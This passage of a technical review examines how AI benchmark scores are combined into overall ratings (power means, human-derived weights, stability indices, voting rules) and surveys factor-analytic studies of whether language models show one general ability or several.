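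The curve of $M_p$ against $p$ is more useful than a single value. If the curve is flat, the system's rating hardly depends on how far high scores are allowed to offset low ones. A steep curve is a reason to look for a very low score. The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means gives much the same information more simply, and *The Token Efficiency Index* treats a large gap as a warning of a possible very low score.

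### Weights taken from human data

Another response to an uneven profile is to keep the arithmetic mean but give some domains more weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights are a strong claim and not a neutral default, because some abilities matter more to the rest of the mind than others. The proposed weight for domain $i$ is

$$w_i = \lambda\, g_i + (1 - \lambda)\, d_i,$$

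where $g_i$ is the domain's loading on the general factor in people, $d_i$ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it, and both are rescaled to add up to 1 across the domains. Reynolds would vary $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9 and publish the resulting range of scores next to the equal-weight score.

The paper's example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. GPT-5 would get 64% with these weights, 7 points more than with equal ones. This is odd because Reynolds begins by objecting that equal weights give too high a score to a system with no memory storage. Such a system loses 10 points for that weakness with equal weights, but only 7 with the example weights.

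The problem comes from using general-factor loadings to measure importance. A high loading is a good reason to give a test more weight when estimating a general factor, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who lacked the ability. Factor analysis can't show this for memory storage, because nearly every healthy adult has it. And in any weighted arithmetic mean, a missing ability lowers the overall score by no more than that ability's weight.

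Human loadings may also be wrong for AI. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but 40% for working memory, which would be surprising in a person. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy" of explaining an AI system's performance with a theory of human cognition merely because its output matches people's. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. On one of its tasks, language models without that training fitted human behaviour about as well, so a good fit was poor evidence of a human-like mechanism.

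Reynolds concedes most of this and offers the human weights as a provisional starting point. The long-term plan is to weaken one component of an AI system at a time, for example by limiting how much it can retain, and see which other scores fall, an experiment that would be unethical in people. If limiting memory storage lowered scores in planning and reasoning, storage would deserve a high weight regardless of its loading in people.

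### Stability over time

Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once, since a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. The paper proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability is how closely the pattern of domain scores holds up under changed conditions, such as a delay, fewer tools or reworded questions. If $r$ is the correlation between the old and new profiles, the index is $(1 + r)/2$.
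- Durable learning is how much of a lesson the system retains. An evaluator teaches it something, tests it at once, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. A system that scores 80% at first and then 60, 40 and 20% has kept 75, 50 and 25% of what it learned, for an index of 0.5.
- Error decay is how far the error rate falls over about five attempts with minimal feedback, with a penalty for attempts that make things worse.

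Durable learning is the most valuable of the three for current models, because testing after a delay shows whether a model kept anything it was taught. The delay alone should hardly affect the reasoning score of a model with frozen parameters, since such a model starts every session afresh.

Profile stability is easier to misread. A new profile uncorrelated with the old one would still get 0.5. If every score fell by half, the correlation would still be 1 and the index would be at its maximum, so Reynolds pairs the index with a measure of the overall level.

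Reynolds combines the indices with a geometric mean, arguing that strength in one kind of stability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.67. The problem with zeros returns, because a model that retained nothing would have a combined index near 0 however well it corrected its errors.

The paper's profiles are illustrations, not measurements, but Reynolds makes a testable prediction. If two systems have totals within 5 points of each other and combined stability indices at least 0.2 apart, the more stable one should do better in real use, such as on long tasks, within six months.

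### Splitting and merging domains

Choosing the list of domains also sets their weights, often unintentionally. CHC theory, the source of the ten domains, traditionally treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, as in the list of 16 abilities that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes from McGrew. If an evaluator merged the storage and retrieval domains and averaged GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40% to get 20%, the model's arithmetic mean over nine domains would be 61%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%, although no test result had changed.

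Splitting a domain can also change the total substantially. Mathematics consists of five narrower abilities, and GPT-5 has full marks in all of them. If each counted as a separate domain, GPT-5's total would be 69%. If the ten speed tasks became separate domains instead, GPT-5 would have full marks in three and zero in seven, and its total would be 44%.

Finer divisions lower the geometric mean especially sharply because they reveal more zeros. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning but 0% for adaptation, one part of reasoning. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the parts would lower the reasoning score to 19% with the original weights and to 5% with equal ones. If zeros were kept rather than raised to a floor, seven of the ten domains would drop to 0. Fourati takes such results as a sign that the published scores are inflated, but almost any system, and many people, would have a zero somewhere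 if skills were divided finely enough.

Under some rules, adding an exact copy of a test doesn't change the ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced one such rule, Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game. One player picks a system to get a high score, and the other picks a task to get a low one. Each system's rating is its expected score against the task player's best strategy. Copies of a test don't affect the ratings because they share the weight that one test would have had. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a later method with the same property.

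The drawback of this protection is that evaluators can't set the weights, because they depend on which systems take part. With GPT-5 as the only system, the task player would always choose memory storage, and the rating would be the minimum, 0. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) rejects such methods partly because they leave no way to make an important task count for more, and because they may use only a few of the available tasks. Protection against copies also doesn't settle whether storage and retrieval are one ability, since the two tests are related but not identical.

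### Combining rankings instead of scores

An evaluator who doubts that the scores share a scale can use only the order in which each test ranks the models. The tests then act like voters and the models like candidates, which makes this a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

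- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on any other candidate.

Majority voting can fail the first condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on formal logic questions, in which accuracy, speed and brevity each count as one vote. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so the vote produces no best model.

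Average ranks and win rates avoid such cycles but fail the last condition. On questions about world history, adding Llama 2 to a table of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below two models it had ranked above. Llama 2 was less accurate than all of them. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 of 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of a consistent ranking, but failures may still be uncommon. Across many small sets of models and measures, majority voting ranked the models consistently in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. When majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside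 it.

#### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found a related problem. They tested whether changes that should be irrelevant could alter the overall ranking. One such change replaces some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models but should preserve their order on that test.

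Spiky leads Steady by 30 points in each of two domains and trails by 50 in the third, so its total is 10 points higher. If half of the first test's answer key were replaced with random answers, Spiky's lead on that test would shrink to 15 points, and Steady's total would be 5 points higher.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes of this kind in seven suites that average scores. They measured each suite's diversity by how much the rankings from its individual tests differ, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. More diverse suites had less stable overall rankings, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and instability.

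| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

These are worst cases, in which a test could lose almost all of its real answers. When every test had to keep at least half of them, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order. Shrinking the score gaps on a test has the same effect as lowering its weight, so the finding means that weights matter most when tests disagree. A better formula can't avoid this. Ten domains chosen to be different will give a ranking that depends heavily on the weights. Tests that agree give a stable ranking because they add little to one another.

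Zhang and Hardt found the same tension in suites that use win rates, where the irrelevant change was to add weaker models, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.61. But win rates, the rule most easily upset by an irrelevant model, are also the hardest to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under the win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean, and 12 under majority voting.

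### Matching the rule to the question

If a domain score is the chance of completing a task in that domain, the choice of average becomes much less arbitrary. The arithmetic mean suits a mixture of jobs that each use one skill. Spiky would complete 63% of them and Steady 60%. If a job needs all three skills and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the scores. Spiky would succeed 8% of the time and Steady 22%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as that product. The harmonic mean suits speeds. A system that processes equal piles of documents at 90, 90 and 10 pages an hour averages about 25 pages an hour, because it spends most of its time on the slow pile.

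When capability scores are combined to judge suitability for a particular job, the weights should reflect what that job requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) derives its weights from answers about how much each activity depends on each capability, then takes a weighted geometric mean. Its capability scale has no zeros, so it needs no floor. GPT-5's scores, by contrast, include a 0 for memory storage. A job that used only mathematics and reasoning in equal parts would get a geometric mean of 84%, but one that also needed memory storage would get 0.

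For unsupervised use, requiring a minimum score in each essential domain is better than using any average. Even the geometric mean lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another, unless the low score is zero. For ranking models whose scores have no common scale, majority voting with a shortlist seems most defensible, but win rates are better if cheating is the main concern.

For tracking progress towards AGI, the arithmetic mean is the best of these single numbers, provided the profile appears beside it. It doesn't need a floor, and small changes in ability produce small changes in the score. The choice of average matters less to the definition of AGI than to measuring progress towards it. A system with 100% in every domain scores 100% under every power mean and every set of weights, so the rules differ only in how far from AGI they place systems that haven't reached it.

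## Factor analyses: one general ability or several?

Averaging domain scores takes the list of domains as given. Factor analysis can test whether AI models' scores support such a list, by treating the models as test takers and checking which benchmark scores correlate. Researchers who tried this between 2023 and 2026 found anywhere from one factor to eight. Some of the disagreement arose because the models and benchmarks changed over those years, and much of the rest because analysts differed in how they decided when to stop adding factors.

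### Deciding how many factors to keep

A battery of $k$ tests has $k$ principal components, and the variance of each is called its eigenvalue. For standardised tests the eigenvalues add up to $k$, so they average 1. A rule of thumb called the Kaiser rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture more variance than a single test does.

The Kaiser rule yields a factor even from random numbers, because at least one eigenvalue exceeds 1 unless every correlation is exactly zero. Small samples inflate the first eigenvalue further. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to remove any real relation between benchmarks. With 22 models and four benchmarks, the first eigenvalue of the shuffled scores exceeded 1.81 in one shuffle out of twenty. With eight models, the corresponding threshold was 2.44, or 61% of the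 total variance.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, turns this comparison into a rule. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the 95th percentile of the eigenvalue in the same position in random data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for factors in AI agents' behavior rather than their abilities, uses 500 simulated data sets of the same size as the real one and stops at the first factor that fails. The choice of rule can matter. For nine models on six benchmarks, Krakauer's second eigenvalue was 1.49, which is high enough to pass the Kaiser rule but below the parallel-analysis cutoff of 1.92. In 65% of the shuffles, the second eigenvalue was higher than 1.49.

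Parallel analysis can also miss real factors when the first one is large, because the first leaves little variance for the others. The earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests has eigenvalues of 2.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. As the number of test takers grows, the eigenvalues of random data approach 1, so the second factor, at 0.9, never passes, although the two clusters are real. A variant of the method replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the variance that each test shares with the others, which is 0.7 in this example. The eigenvalues become 2.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. Those of random data now approach 0, so the second factor passes if the sample is large enough. The study of agents' behaviour uses this variant and Krakauer uses the original, so Krakauer's failure to confirm a second factor is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

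An analyst can also fit a model with a chosen number of factors and check how well it reproduces the correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, use four fit indices. The CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which no two tests are related, and should be at least 0.95. The SRMR is the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations, and the RMSEA measures misfit after allowing for the model's complexity. Both should be at most 0.08. Hardy and colleagues describe two extreme models to compare. One gives each benchmark a separate factor and sets the correlations between factors to zero, as they say many leaderboards implicitly do. The other has one factor shared by all questions on all benchmarks.

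An analyst can rotate the factors without changing any prediction, so they cannot use fit to choose how to describe them. In one two-factor solution for the verbal and spatial battery, all four tests load 0.74 on the first factor, while the verbal tests load 0.39 and the spatial tests −0.39 on the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the verbal tests load 0.80 on one factor and 0.25 on the other, and the spatial tests have the reverse loadings. Both versions reproduce every correlation exactly, although the first looks like a general ability plus a contrast between verbal and spatial tests, and the second looks like two skills.

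Varimax, a common rotation, favours a description in terms of several separate skills because it tends to produce loadings that are either large or close to zero, and it keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate, so a general ability can appear as a correlation between them. A list of skills from a varimax rotation is therefore not evidence against a general ability.

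### Three factors in the models of 2020 to 2023

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from the HELM suite. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023, and the strongest were versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average.

The number of factors was chosen with the Hull method, which looks for the best balance between fit and simplicity. This gave three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. The comprehension factor covers tasks such as summarising news and answering questions about a passage. The reasoning factor covers mathematics and pattern puzzles. The core language modelling factor mostly covers predicting the next piece of a text.

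According to the abstract, language model capabilities "are not monolithic". That is a fair description of the loadings, but it doesn't rule out a general factor. After an oblique rotation, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. A general factor can reproduce any three such correlations, as it could for the three domains of adaptive behaviour. Here comprehension would load on it at 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43, so comprehension could itself be the general factor.

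The factor model also fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples, and it sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups. The grouping is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the first method, though both analyses used the same 29 language models.

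A few unusual models strongly influenced the result. Two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, one small version of InstructGPT scored four standard deviations below the mean and accounts for more than half of the variance.

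All three of those models had instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Across the sample, instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. The separation between these two factors therefore partly reflects which models had instruction tuning, which was new in 2022. Nearly every model in use today has had it, so the same tasks might not split the same way now.

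### A general factor in 591 open models

Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific fields. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73.

They had planned to fit a general factor above those four abilities, but the model gave two of the abilities a negative variance, which is impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.87 and gave one test a loading above 1.

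Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a second factor. With extra links between three pairs of similar tests, the model had a CFI of 0.98 and an SRMR of 0.025, although its RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly too high. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the planned model, because they developed the final model after seeing what failed on the same data. As Kearns stresses, they never found an acceptable model with the four abilities they started from.

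The tests were also fairly alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. They add that many of the tests were very long and so very reliable, which also raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still somewhat above the 0.55 to 0.60 typical when people take verbal tests.

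Strangely, the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics subtest, one classed as fluid reasoning and the other as quantitative knowledge. European history correlated at 0.68 with the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Measurement error can't fully explain the low correlation, since two tests as reliable as the elementary mathematics sets could correlate at up to 0.80. These results suggest that a question's subject was a poor guide to which scores correlated strongly.

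Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (learned expertise). Krakauer cites them as concluding that it reflects achievement, which goes further than they did. Gignac argued in an earlier paper that the evidence for achievement might be stronger, partly because an intelligence test needs problems that are new to the test taker. Results from the 12 tests could hardly settle the question, because none was a good measure of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

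### Eight skills from 44 tasks

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the widest battery, testing 60 models on 44 tasks, from judging the sentiment of a film review to answering graduate-level science questions. The open models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. Most commercial models of 2026 are far more capable.

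They chose eight factors by combining the Kaiser rule with a target of 85% of the variance, and applied a varimax rotation. With help from language models, they named the factors:

- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- reading and summarising long documents
- truthful instruction following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
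- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of this solution more thoroughly than the other studies did. They measured the angle between old and new factors, where 0 degrees means no change and 90 degrees means no relation. Leaving out any one task moved the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, and leaving out 30% of the models moved them by less than 14 degrees. Extracting six or seven factors instead of eight changed the solution by 43 to 60 degrees, which they take as a sign that eight is the right number.

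A stable factor reflects a real pattern in the data, but differences in how models respond to a style of prompt could be as stable as differences in ability. Some of the eight factors look doubtful. The highest positive loadings for social and ethical judgement are only 0.38 and 0.33. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on truthful instruction following, so one model out of 60 accounts for nearly half of that factor's variance. The top model for graduate-level reasoning was Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model that few people would expect to rank first. Maimon and colleagues attribute its rank to its scientific training data, but the factor may just be mislabelled.

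Across 13 models, scores on the entailment factor correlated at −0.81 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. Maimon and colleagues suggest that models with high scores give cautious, rigid answers that people dislike. If so, the factor at least partly measures style.

### One factor and three neuropsychological tests

In early 2026, a study with a much larger sample again supported a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They infer that many benchmarks measure the same thing. This result would also appear if each benchmark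 drew on several shared skills, as Thomson's sampling theory predicts for people.

To look beyond those benchmarks, the researchers adapted three tests that clinicians use with patients into a suite called NeuroCognition. Two of them, Raven's matrices and a card-sorting game, also appear in *A Definition of AGI*. The third, a spatial working memory test, hides tokens in boxes, and the player has to find them without reopening boxes that can't contain one.

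The evaluators showed the models the full record of earlier moves at every turn, so the memory test required much less remembering. Eleven people who played the box game averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it, so remembering had been their main difficulty. Several models did badly even with the record when they saw the boxes only as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text contained no new information.

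Ten models took all three tests, and their combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The 0.87 correlation comes from only six models, and its interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

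These results suggest that visual reasoning may be separate from the main factor in standard benchmark scores. A factor analysis that included the new tests could check this, but Haznitrama and colleagues did not attempt one, and ten models would be too few.

The human players largely agreed on which versions of the games were harder, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human ordering about as well, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative, so it would be hard to justify placing them on a human scale for these games.

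### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changed as developers changed how they build models. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models from December 2025. Fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, so most of the analysis uses the 22 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), or the 19 that also have scores on the science test GPQA Diamond.

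Across all 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone explains 47 to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed a linear trend over time, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so progress over time does not fully account for the general factor.

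Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks with the most complete data.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

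According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest when every company relied on larger models and more data. It weakened as companies began to specialise, and weakened further with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. In this last period, a second component seems to separate searching deeply for an answer from recalling a broad range of facts.

#### The last figure rests on four models

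Krakauer calls statistical conclusions from such a small sample provisional, and the two-factor split of the last period only a descriptive observation. Parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks. The 64% establishes little, because if four models took four unrelated tests, chance correlations alone would give the first component between 50 and 67% of the variance on average, assuming normally distributed scores. Even with seven models, one shuffle in twenty produced a first component of more than 64%.

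The paper also overstates the size of the second component. It gives an eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period, but the first component already accounts for 64% of the total of 4, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44. The error looks like a mismatch between two formulas for the variance, which inflates eigenvalues by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. Correcting for it lowers the last period's second eigenvalue to 1.41 and the first period's from 1.24 to 0.83, which is below the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1. For the two middle periods, the paper's appendix lists lower values that agree with this correction.

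#### The earlier decline

The drop between the second and third periods is better supported. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that time can't explain this, because each period lasted a year or less, and concludes that the models really had become less alike.

Seven models are still very few. If two benchmarks correlated at 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among the next seven, chance could easily explain the difference. Averaging several correlations reduces this noise only a little when they all come from the same models.

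Correlations can also fall without any specialisation, because the models are closer together in ability. Suppose a shared ability contributes 90 units of variance to each benchmark's scores, and something specific to that benchmark contributes 10. Two such benchmarks correlate at 90/100, or 0.9. In a group of models whose standard deviation in the shared ability is a third as large, the shared variance falls to 10 units and the correlation to 10/20, or 0.5. Average scores in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which reduced how much the models' scores could differ, particularly on tests where the best models scored close to 100%.

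When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single sample, the first component on four benchmarks always explained at least 90% of the variance. This doesn't refute the decline, because the wide gap between the oldest and newest models would hide it. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% on ten newer benchmarks, which shows that a strong general factor was still present in 2026, although their sample also mixed models of very different ability.

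#### Trade-offs beneath the general factor

Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer reads this as evidence of trade-offs between skills.

Most of that result follows from arithmetic. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with scores that must add up to almost zero. A model above zero on one benchmark therefore has to be below zero on others. For five tests with equal variances, the remaining correlations average exactly −1/4, whatever the models' abilities.

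The differences among the ten correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. The execution pair remained fairly well correlated over time, but the reasoning pair's correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

The general factor's weights were almost identical before and after DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. Krakauer also emphasizes this change, calling it a "great rotation", but the factor rotated by only 6.4 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.994.

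Maimon and colleagues tested for change differently, by fitting their eight factors to 48 older models and using them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The error was 0.10 for the older models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones, on a scale where 1 is roughly the error from predicting the average every time. They conclude that new models mostly vary along the same set of skills. But the figures could also mean that one generation's factors describe the next generation noticeably worse.

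### Why the counts differ

The five studies made different choices at nearly every step.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | A general factor and one smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
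| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | One factor |

The choice of rule alone can change how many factors an analysis keeps. Haznitrama and colleagues' first factor explained 75% of the variance, so a target of 85% would have required at least two. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, which it calls consistent with a general ability, but that up to three factors pass parallel analysis on the same data. The researchers used three, and found that two, or more than three, sometimes predicted scores better. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which models how skills grow as developers scale up their models, tried every number from one to twelve and selected four.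 If the aim is prediction, the best number depends on what the analyst wants to predict and how much data there is, and it needn't match the number of separate abilities.

The choice of tests limits what an analysis can find. A factor usually needs about three tests to define it, so ten benchmarks could hardly have yielded eight factors. HELM had four language-modelling tasks, and without them Burnell and colleagues could not have found a language-modelling factor. In Krakauer's data, the first component explains 93% of the variance on four benchmarks, but only 62% when GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are added. But the sample also shrank from 22 models to nine, so the new tests may not explain the whole drop.

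Tests that are too easy or too hard can create spurious factors. For example, four models might differ in only one ability, with only the weakest failing two easy tests and only the strongest passing two hard ones. The easy tests would correlate perfectly with each other, as would the hard ones, but an easy test and a hard test would correlate at only 0.33. An analyst would find two factors and might name them after the questions' subjects. Something like this probably happened in the 44-task battery, where Maimon and colleagues noticed that easy tasks grouped in the first factor regardless of subject, while harder tasks on the same subjects formed separate factors.

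Missing scores add to the problem because they aren't missing at random. Developers no longer report scores on old tests such as HellaSwag for new models, and nobody runs the newest tests on GPT-2. Benchmarks from different years therefore have few models in common, and an analysis limited to models with scores on every benchmark leaves out many of the comparisons that could reveal a change over time.

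The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will show a large general factor on almost any set of tests, while a sample of similar models makes differences in training more visible. So the results for 29 early models, or for the small open models of 2024, don't necessarily apply to GPT-6 Astra and its rivals.

A large general factor appears in some form in most of these analyses, and it could remain even if the better-supported doubts about method are right. The evidence for the smaller factors is much weaker, since no two studies found the same set. The larger problem for a profile like the one in *A Definition of AGI* is that the five factor analyses used almost entirely text-based tests, and none included long-term memory storage or hearing. We won't know whether those two domains are distinct from the general factor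 in AI systems until someone gives several tests of each to a few dozen models of similar ability.

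## Why benchmark scores rise and fall together

Most analyses of AI benchmarks find a general factor. It could reflect a general ability, but anything that raises many scores at once would produce the same factor. For example, a company may work on many skills at the same time, or build a bigger model that does better at nearly everything. Several studies have tried to work out how much of the general factor such causes explain.

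### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, so the data may look more orderly than a complete set of results would.

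The first component captures about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across the 12 most heavily weighted benchmarks, which include science questions, competition mathematics, programming and games.

The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". A similar contrast appeared in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

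Epoch considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

Benchmark scores look almost the same whether a single ability affects all of them or companies with more money and staff work harder on every ability. Suppose a single ability contributes 3 units of variance to every benchmark's scores, and something specific to each benchmark contributes 1. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 3/4. If instead differences in companies' overall effort contribute 3 units and a company's luck with each particular ability contributes 1, the correlation is again 3/4. Factor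 analysis of those correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

An experiment could help show whether benchmark scores rise together because skills depend on a shared underlying ability or because developers work on many skills at once. If a developer trained a model only on legal work and its chemistry improved as much as its law, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has worked on and checking whether scores on it follow the first component. They should if there is a shared ability, but not if the pattern comes from what developers choose to work on.

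Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmarks. Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games were a small test of this kind, and Claude Opus 5's modest improvement on them fits the contingent world slightly better.

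Epoch also counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But Spearman's theory included specific abilities as well as a general one, so a small second component is compatible with either world. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, though Epoch notes that such data might also improve performance on other tasks.

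Why benchmark scores rise together matters for forecasting. If they do so only because developers invest in improving each one, broad progress would depend on that investment continuing.

### Causes that are not abilities

Model size is a single cause that raises many benchmark scores, but it is a design choice, not an ability. Age has a similar effect among children. In a group aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age.

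A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Size explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, according to Kearns. Model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, the largest of the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found.

Size is only part of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of data. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, reflects both size and data. Newer models tend to have had more compute and better data, so Krakauer's correction for release date, which left a strong first component, probably also removed some of the effect of scale.

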